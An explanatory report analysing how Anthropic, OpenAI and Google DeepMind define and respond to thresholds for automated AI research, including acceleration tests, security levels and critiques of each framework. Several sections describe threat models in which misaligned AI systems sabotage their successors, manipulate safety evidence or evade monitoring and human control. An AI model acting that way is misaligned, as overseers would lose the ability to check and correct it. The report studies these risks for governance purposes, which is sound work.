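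Anthropic could meet the acceleration test while people still did much of the research. Progress would have to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. It would also have to be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, so a single unusually large jump in the past does not raise the required speed.

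Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. "Plausible" is a fairly low standard of proof for the cause, much weaker than "probable". This is sensible for a warning, because a company may not be able to separate the effect of automation from everything else that changed in the same year.

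Anthropic can act before a doubling appears in its data, because the test covers expected as well as observed rates of progress. It used this option in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

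### How much is doubled progress?

Anthropic illustrates the acceleration test with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make that computing power three times as effective. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two normal years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

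If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve by a factor of 81 / 3 = 27 to reach the 81-fold increase. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms must therefore improve at three times their usual rate for the overall rate of progress to double.

The speed-up needed to double the pace of progress depends on how much of normal progress comes from computing power. If that share is s, measured in logarithmic terms, and computing power keeps growing as before, everything else has to improve at (2 − s)/(1 − s) times its usual rate. That is 3 times when s is 0.5, as in Anthropic's example, and 6 times when s is 0.8. Automated researchers would therefore find it much harder to double the pace of a field where most progress comes from added computing power.

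The 2024 test also required two years of progress in one. Its threshold was 1,000-fold growth instead of 81-fold because its baseline was higher. Anthropic based it on estimates of actual growth and included improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools.

| | 2024 test | Example in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of growth in a normal year | 4.2x computing power, 2.8x algorithms, 3x improvements after training | 3x computing power, 3x algorithms |
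| Total growth in a normal year | 35x | 9x |
| Two years of growth in one | 1,225x, rounded to about 1,000x | 81x |
| Needed from sources other than computing power, if its growth does not change | about 290x instead of 8.4x | 27x instead of 3x |
| Speed-up this requires, in logarithmic terms | about 2.7 times | 3 times |

The more important change is in the baseline. The 2024 test compared progress with a fixed historical average, which outsiders could in principle check, although Anthropic's figure for improvements after training was an informal estimate. The current test partly compares progress with what would have happened without AI, which Anthropic has to estimate because nobody can observe it.

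#### Productivity and progress

The February 2026 wording could be read as setting a much weaker threshold, under which a model only had to double researchers' productivity. After readers pointed this out, Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

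Its own example shows how large the difference can be. If doubled productivity did double the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. With computing power still growing threefold, total progress would be 27-fold a year instead of the normal ninefold. That is a year and a half of normal progress in one year, since 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27.

Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same calculation would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The true effect would probably be smaller, because researchers also need chips for their experiments.

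Faster growth in computing power could make up some of the difference. If better models brought in enough money for computing power to grow ninefold a year, algorithms would need to improve only ninefold as well for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. But Anthropic lists computing power among the causes it has to distinguish from automation, so it might not count a doubling that happened this way. The economic feedback loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips, could therefore speed up progress a great deal without clearly meeting the test.

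### The narrower test of July 2026

The April 2026 version had only one baseline, the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, the company added a comparison with its fastest past progress. It explained the change by citing a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI might make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace stayed constant or even fell.

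Suppose that AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year on some index. Chips then become scarce, and without help from AI the pace would fall to 4 points. Automated AI research brings it back up to 10. Under the April baseline, progress has more than doubled, because 10 is more than twice 4. Under the July version, the pace would also have to reach 20, twice what it used to be, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold reached.

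Anthropic argues that the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset the help from AI, which would keep progress at the same pace. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it also raised the bar in a less visible way, by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, rather than only that it could, as in April.

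The change is reasonable if the danger is that progress outruns safeguards, since a steady pace leaves a company about as much time as it had before. It is less reassuring for oversight, because AI accounts for more than half of the progress in the example, so people may understand much less of the research even though it is no faster. The pace could also jump well above its old level if the supply of chips recovered, even without further improvement in the AI researchers, and this test would have given the company no warning.

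### Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings

Both tests could miss a misaligned AI system that has a great deal of access but does little to speed up research. Anthropic covers that case with a separate threshold, which it introduced in version 3.0 as "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" and later renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. It must be plausible that these systems could, if directed toward that goal, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

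Anthropic expects this to matter first inside large AI companies, where AI systems could manipulate the training and deployment of their successors and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. This closely resembles the misalignment cycle Pistillo and colleagues describe.

The new threshold now covers the concern behind AI R&D-4 and fits it better. Whether a model could commit sabotage depends less on whether it can do a junior researcher's job than on its access, how much people rely on it and how well it can deceive them. A model could reach the new threshold long before it doubled the pace of progress, and a model that was excellent at research but had no access to anything sensitive might not reach it.

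When people review less of the research, ordinary errors get through as well as sabotage, and neither this threshold nor the acceleration test covers those errors.

Anthropic's plan for this threshold is mainly disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which will describe its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first of its "autonomy" threat models. Its safety argument includes the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

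Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only just plausible, a developer might point to what its models cannot do. Later, it would probably need some combination of code review, limits on what AI systems can access, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate people.

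### Planned and recommended safeguards

Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that the risk depends on every developer, and that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development. The same reasoning led it to drop its earlier commitment to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. The table groups the safeguards for automated research by the problem they mainly address.

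| Problem | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Become better at finding jailbreaks internally than the participants in its bug bounty are collectively. | Make a strong argument that no user or team, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through products or stolen weights. |
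| Malicious insiders | Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. | Make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. |
| Misaligned AI systems | Assess models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings. Look for training data or processes that conflict with Anthropic's published principles for its models. | Make a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. |
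| Outside scrutiny | Publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert. | Let third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. |

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and a bug bounty pays outsiders who find one. The recommendation on theft would probably require security at about SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic adds an exception for states and developers already bound by a credible safety regime, which would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

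Anthropic makes an unusually broad recommendation on insiders: it wants controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its internal rules on AI use. This safeguard is the most relevant to the fear that a small group inside a company could use automated research to seize power. On misaligned systems, Anthropic warns that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments, so it recommends that analysts seriously consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

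Anthropic has made progress on its plan. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched the security research projects, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 it met its goal of outperforming its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. That goal concerned the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it is evidence about product misuse, not about the safety of automated research.

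A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, Anthropic has to show a fuller version to at least one external reviewer, who then comments on it publicly.

### Objections to the rewrite

Much now depends on what counts as a "strong argument", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about this. It would prefer third parties to judge. Until they do, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate.

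The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this leaves outsiders to rely on trust. He calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He doesn't think the commitments reflect the risks of powerful AI, especially those of automated research. He approves of the recommendations on insiders and on SL4 security, but points out that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account, doing less would not be enough.

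Anthropic replies that no single developer can ensure safety across the industry. That explains why following the recommendations alone might not be enough, but it does not show that falling short of them would be safe. The company's better defence is that stopping alone could make things worse, but that depends on how its rivals would behave, which is hard to predict.

The criticism also matters for other companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the first version of the policy tied defined levels of ability to specific safeguards. It notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If companies and legislators also copy the newer design, they will need a way to judge whether a developer's argument is strong enough.

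Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, defends its flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In the policy itself, Anthropic writes that fixed lists of controls for future models have proved too rigid, and that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

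The history of this threshold gives Karnofsky some support. Anthropic needed five definitions in 21 months. It found one of its two 2025 levels increasingly hard to rule out, and it had to correct ambiguous wording from February 2026 within weeks. A company that had bound itself firmly to any of these versions might have taken burdensome measures for poor reasons, or failed to act when it should have.

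The same history also illustrates Mowshowitz's concern. Anthropic narrowed the acceleration test on July 8, 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 15, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic had a coherent reason for the change, but when a company writes, applies and can amend a definition, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting the definition or loosening it for convenience.

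Anthropic's later conduct counts against the more cynical reading. It declared the threshold met on November 10, five days after METR published its review, although it could have waited for clearer evidence from its current models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month. Anthropic's plan for automated research does not include such a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. The company gave a similar reason for its first threshold in 2024.

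## What is OpenAI's case for its thresholds?

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main danger of automated AI research is that it could move too fast for people to oversee. OpenAI calls the ability to automate this research "AI self-improvement" and sets two thresholds for it. The High threshold is an early warning and requires stronger security. The Critical threshold requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but years' worth of progress could happen before a model speeds up research enough to meet this threshold.

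### From model autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put self-improvement under "model autonomy" rather than in a separate category for AI research. Model autonomy also covered the abilities to carry out long tasks without human direction and to survive and replicate outside the company's control.

Version 2, from April 2025, split the model autonomy category. Self-improvement became one of three Tracked Categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities, so OpenAI tests major new models for it and prepares safeguards in advance. The rest of model autonomy moved to a list of Research Categories because OpenAI thought those threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

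OpenAI said it made the split because self-improvement needs different tests and carries a distinct risk, "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose consequences could be severe and are hard to predict. The separation makes sense, since a model could do excellent research inside a company and still be unable to survive outside it.

Version 2 still appears to be in force. On August 18, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised that the framework would "evolve" but gave no new thresholds or date. OpenAI has since described new practices, such as safety cases for training, but by early December it did not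 appear to have published a successor.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. It had not done so by September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity under version 2. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but it still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

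### What each threshold requires

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it causes a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. |
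| Stated danger | Self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". | "[O]ur current oversight practices are insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks". |
| Response | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. |

OpenAI does not name any harm that a model at the High threshold for self-improvement would cause. Elsewhere in the framework, High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. For self-improvement, High is the point by which OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical, because these take a long time to build.

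The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this threshold "not too high" and says that models below it "aren't scary in this category". That seems right, because if such an assistant doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, overall progress would be only about one and a half times as fast as normal, by the calculation that Anthropic uses.

The required security controls, which include strict access limits, continuous monitoring and independent audits, mainly protect against intruders and malicious insiders. At High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. It has no such rule for self-improvement, although research assistants do most of their work inside the company. OpenAI partly addresses this in its list of Research Categories,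 where one potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above.

OpenAI's example for the Critical threshold is a generational improvement like the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks. That is five times the 2024 pace, so equivalent progress would have taken about 20 weeks that year. OpenAI describes the Critical level as fully automated AI research, but a model could meet the speed criterion while people still did part of the work.

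A fivefold pace is very demanding. Suppose half of normal progress comes from added computing power, as in Anthropic's example, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. Everything else would then have to improve nine times as fast as usual, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 9) = 5. To double the pace, everything else would have to improve only three times as fast.

The halt at Critical may be only partial. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it let some training and evaluation continue under its strictest controls and kept many other workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also writes the missing standard itself, so it could end a halt over self-improvement once it was satisfied with its own specification and had shown that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk during development.

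### From speed to lost control

OpenAI explains the Critical threshold in one sentence of its framework. It argues that faster research makes new abilities and their risks appear sooner, and that the company's existing oversight cannot find and reduce all of those risks in time, including risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself".

OpenAI's procedures show how the first part could happen. Before a major release, the company runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders. The group can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory experiments or assessments by outside experts, before it recommends safeguards. If a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, the next one could easily arrive before such a study was finished. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year, but at the Critical pace, 13 generations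 would arrive in a year instead of two or three.

This explains how OpenAI could miss a dangerous ability, but not how people would lose control. OpenAI said more about losing control in September 2026, when it proposed international standards for advanced AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's concern that as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct the work and could lose practical control over how AI develops. AI could then become "more dangerous, less aligned, and, on the whole, a danger to people". OpenAI added that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

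In this fuller account, people lose control partly because they no longer understand the research. A test of speed, like Anthropic's acceleration test, would not detect this if the research were progressing at an ordinary pace.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger more directly, listing self-improvement among the causes of loss of control and setting three tiers of risk. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. The Critical threshold for self-improvement does not mention deception, so OpenAI could reach it with an honest, easily monitored model.

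OpenAI's phrase refers to its "current" oversight practices, but oversight could speed up too. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks automated research could strengthen alignment research. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. If these efforts succeed, a fivefold pace might be manageable. But people would then depend on AI systems to check whether other AI systems are safe, which is risky if the systems share the same faults.

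OpenAI's latest proposal relies less on speed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI would base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would let developers pass the first threshold only if they could monitor their models well enough. Such a threshold would depend on a model's capability, regardless of how long it took to build. OpenAI proposed this as a principle for the whole industry and has not added it to its own framework.

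### Does self-improvement meet OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. An indirect harm is hard to test against these criteria because it includes both the acceleration of AI research and the catastrophe that might follow, and the answers depend on which of the two is assessed.

| Criterion | Acceleration of AI research | Later catastrophe, such as loss of control |
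|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm. | The path has begun, but nobody has suffered harm. | Yes, although OpenAI leaves out the last steps. |
| **Measurable:** evaluations can closely track the potential for harm. | Roughly. | Doubtful, because the harm also depends on how good the company's oversight is. |
| **Severe:** thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. | No. | Yes. |
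| **Net new:** the outcome was impossible with the tools of 2021. | Yes. | Yes. |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or cannot repair it. | No, because the company can slow down. | Probably, if people cannot regain control. |

Loss of control is severe and irremediable, but it is much harder to measure in advance than acceleration, which is neither. OpenAI therefore needs loss of control to meet the criteria of severity and irremediability, and acceleration to meet the criterion of measurability.

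OpenAI could reasonably reply that this is also true of its other categories. When it tests whether a model can help with a biological weapon, it measures skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work, which are an early step on the path to deaths, rather than the deaths themselves. On this view, an indirect harm qualifies as long as the early step is measurable and the eventual harm is severe.

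That reply works best when the steps in between are well understood. A person who wants to release a pathogen and gains the ability to make one is close to causing mass death. A company that doubles or quintuples its pace of research might cause a catastrophe or might cure diseases sooner, depending on what it develops and how well it checks the results. Two companies could use the same model and face very different risks, and an evaluation of the model alone would not show the difference. OpenAI also describes the acceleration as "hard-to-track", which does not help its case on measurability.

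The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also fits poorly with a test that takes several months to pass, because for most of that time OpenAI could presumably still stop. Its best answer is that it may lose the chance to stop without anyone noticing, for example if a misaligned system had already influenced its successors. OpenAI seems aware of the difficulty, since it calls the risk only "potentially irremediable".

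OpenAI could instead have put self-improvement among its Research Categories, which include capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. Research that moves too fast for oversight fits that description well. Meta's framework partly inspired the five criteria, yet Meta gave automated AI research no threshold of its own. The criteria evidently leave a lot of room for judgement.

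OpenAI used the same criteria to drop persuasion, which it had tracked in 2023, and argued that many of the problems need a response from society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive", because OpenAI remains responsible even if society also needs to act. Treating self-improvement differently is easier to defend, because acceleration happens inside the company, where OpenAI can do more about it than anyone else, and the danger could arrive while OpenAI waits for perfect measurements. That is a good reason to track self-improvement, but it differs from the five that OpenAI lists.

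### Is the speed test too late?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong from May 2, 2026, argues that OpenAI would recognise a Critical model far too late. The test requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", but OpenAI does not say how many. If it means six, the company would make as much progress before the model met the test as it would in 30 months at the 2024 pace. The post rounds this up to about three years.

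At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would make about six and a half improvements the size of o1 to o3 in six months, compared with only one at the 2024 pace. Even if "several months" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace, or just over three generations.

These figures favor OpenAI because they are based on the pace jumping straight from normal to fivefold and staying there. If the pace instead rose steadily over a year, that year would add 36 months of progress before the six months began. The pace might also keep rising after it reached fivefold, as the LessWrong post predicts.

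This delay undermines OpenAI's own argument. If a fivefold pace makes oversight inadequate, the company would spend those months building models it could not properly check before it had to halt. The long period keeps OpenAI from halting development over one unusually quick release, which might come from a lucky idea, a delivery of new chips or a change in the release schedule. But OpenAI could guard against such false alarms and still act earlier, for instance by adding temporary safeguards as soon as the pace reached fivefold and deciding later whether to halt.

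OpenAI has some room to do this under its current framework. It requires additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that already have. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A company that applied these rules strictly would not wait six months. However, the rules depend on a good forecast, and OpenAI does not say what evidence of future acceleration would be enough.

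### Does the test for a superhuman researcher help?

OpenAI calls the speed test a "lagging indicator" and the test for a superhuman research scientist a "leading indicator". Meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold, so the speed test's lateness would matter less if OpenAI could reliably recognise a superhuman researcher first. The LessWrong post dismisses this argument because a model that already does AI research better than the best people leaves little time to prepare.

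The test could still give a real warning. If such a model appeared suddenly, OpenAI would have to halt before the model had done months of research. Progress might not speed up much at first, because experiments need chips and training runs take time, so the warning might come long before one from the speed test.

The test helps much less if the acceleration comes from many copies of a model that is a good researcher but no better than a human expert. Together, the copies might still speed up research enormously. If they made progress four times as fast as in 2024 for two years, OpenAI would make eight years of progress at the 2024 pace without meeting either Critical test. Only the High threshold would apply, and its one firm requirement is better security.

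OpenAI also gives no benchmark or method for deciding that a model is a superhuman research scientist. AI systems' abilities are often uneven, so a model might write and debug code far better than any person but choose experiments badly. OpenAI does not say whether the model would have to be better at everything, better on average, or just more productive. Without a definition, the test is most likely to fail when OpenAI has strong reasons to keep going. The leading test therefore answers the objection only for a sudden breakthrough that OpenAI recognises quickly.

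The post similarly criticises the speed test because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. It cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch of the pace of algorithmic progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The post suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already fall within this uncertainty, but the interval spans only about a threefold range. Its stronger point is that many recent gains come from later stages of training, where progress is even harder to measure.

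It proposes a simpler rule: developers should halt when a model's time horizon on METR's tests reaches two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. In the comments, one reader gave reasons to stop right away. Someone replied, agreeing that an immediate pause would be ideal but saying that a future red line would be more politically acceptable.

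This rule would give an earlier and clearer warning, but evaluators would need many tasks that take people months, and these are expensive to design and to compare with human work. A long time horizon also shows what a model can do, but not how much it has sped up research or weakened oversight. The rule would probably work better as a trigger for outside review than as the only reason to halt.

### Who decides, and what rivals can change

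The post mainly calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At present OpenAI's leadership decides, advised by a Safety Advisory Group that it appoints, and it can act without waiting for the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The post notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the published safety report for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since begun admitting outside assessors, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, but they evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

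OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. The post calls this an escape hatch. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The exception makes more sense for biological weapons than for self-improvement. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm. But a rival losing control of its research does not make it any safer for OpenAI to lose control too. There would then be two companies whose systems nobody could properly check. A strict reading of OpenAI's conditions should therefore rule out the exception in most cases of self-improvement, though OpenAI itself would decide how strictly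 to read them.

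## What is Google DeepMind's case for its thresholds?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argues that automated AI research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" and so make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets two thresholds for such research, one for models that could speed up AI progress and one for models that could replace research teams. The company recommends tighter security for models at these thresholds than for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. In 2024, it began with the narrower concern that malicious outsiders might use a model to build dangerous AI of their own.

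### From misuse to a wider risk

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had two CCLs for AI research, and the company has since reworded both.

| Version | Speeding up research | Automating research |
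|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The model could greatly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. | The model could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of what human labour costs. |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The model can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. | The model could automate all of it at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools. |
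| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | The model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with "historical rates". | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. |

The change from three times to twice may not have lowered the bar. Version 1.0's figure covered only algorithms, while version 2.0's covered AI progress as a whole. In Anthropic's example, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, so the two figures could describe the same acceleration.

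In version 1.0, both thresholds were about misuse. If Google badly managed a model that had reached either threshold, malicious people could use it to develop advanced AI themselves. At the lower threshold, the company expected more harm only if AI models had by then acquired other dangerous abilities, such as those it tracked in biology and hacking. It dropped that condition at the higher threshold, where it thought AI capabilities might grow hyperbolically (faster than exponentially). Version 1.0 listed the possibility that AI systems might themselves act against people as a topic for later.

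Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) still treated AI research as a form of misuse, but the company already doubted that this covered the whole problem. It wrote that it might need measures beyond security and deployment safeguards so that safety work and social institutions could keep adapting while AI development sped up.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) made AI research a separate category and gave three reasons for concern. A model that can speed up AI research may also be better at undermining human control. Its usefulness may tempt companies to deploy it more widely, which raises the risk. And outsiders who misuse it might obtain or spread other powerful models. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) adds that companies would probably build such models into AI development, where the models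 might act in ways nobody directed.

Version 3.1 kept both definitions and still appears to be in force. It was the latest version on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026, and Google used that version's thresholds in October to assess a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

### A risk factor for other harms

A risk factor makes a harm more likely without being the harm itself, as high blood pressure does for a stroke. Google DeepMind describes research ability as a "cross-cutting" risk factor because it can contribute to severe harm "through misalignment, misuse or structural risks". This claim is more modest than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind only has to show that faster research makes a range of catastrophes harder to prevent, not that it leads to one particular catastrophe.

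Google DeepMind does not define structural risk, even in the glossary it added in version 3.1, but earlier versions suggest what it means. In version 2.0, the company worried about whether social institutions could adapt and about progress reaching "potentially destabilizing levels". In version 3.0, it mentioned the incentive to deploy models more widely. Structural risk therefore seems to come from the pace of change, or from pressure on companies and governments, and can arise without a malicious user or a misaligned model.

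Suppose a regulator takes two years to write rules for testing AI systems that run hospitals. Meanwhile, hospitals that keep their older systems lose staff and patients to those that adopt a newer kind, so by the time the rules take effect, hospitals have switched to systems that the tests do not suit. If these systems fail in a way that the tests could not detect, many people may die even though every company obeyed the law. Structural risk could also include a company or state using its lead in AI to escape outside control, but Google DeepMind does not mention that danger.

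This wider case covers harms that an argument about theft would miss. It is also hard to test, because neither threshold measures how well society is managing AI risks. The danger of a doubled pace of progress might depend on whether regulators and safety researchers had good AI tools of their own. Google DeepMind does not estimate how much a given acceleration would raise the chance of harm, or explain how any structural risk would lead to an injury.

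Google DeepMind has broadened its case for the thresholds but not its safeguards. In version 2.0, the company said it was researching responses that would help institutions keep up. It dropped that passage from the next two versions and announced no such response in either.

### What counts as acceleration or automation

Under version 3.1, a model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when someone has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates as a result. ML R&D stands for machine learning research and development. This threshold fits poorly with Google DeepMind's definition of a CCL as a minimum set of abilities, because it describes something that has already happened. Version 2.0 also covered models that *could* cause such an acceleration. Dropping these models makes the threshold easier to check against the company's own records,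 but the warning comes later.

Flynn and colleagues say the company "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, but in this definition it removed the only number and replaced a fixed baseline with an undefined one. Suppose AI progress becomes 30% faster every year. After three years it would be about 2.2 times as fast as at the start (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). That would exceed the example in version 2.0 if the starting pace was the 2020–2024 average. But progress would be only 1.3 times as fast as in the year before, so someone who took "historical rates" to include recent years could conclude that it had not accelerated substantially.

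Version 2.0 gave the doubling only as an example, and there is no agreed way to measure AI progress, so its removal matters less than it might seem. Still, outsiders could have used it to argue that Google had passed the threshold. They now also have to guess whether "AI progress" means progress at Google or across the industry.

A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it could do everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable. "Any" most naturally means that the model could replace every such team. On a looser reading, replacing one team would be enough, and that could happen much sooner.

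The automation threshold does not count safety teams, so a model could reach it while being poor at safety research. This is sensible because society is most likely to fall behind when a model speeds up capabilities but not protection. The cost condition is also easier to meet than in 2024, when the model had to be much cheaper than human researchers. Now it only has to cost about the same.

### Why stolen research models worry Google DeepMind

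For each threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection for model weights on RAND's five-level scale.

| Threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Large-scale manipulation | SL2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | SL3 |
| Automation of AI research | SL4 |

The company added SL2+ to the scale. It is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

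Google DeepMind would guard a model that could help with AI research more closely than one that could help with a biological weapon. Its reasoning depends on who would gain from stealing a model and whether they could do it. It thinks people with few or moderate resources would gain the most from help with biological weapons, and that they are unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft. States might want a model that is good at hacking, but defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft.

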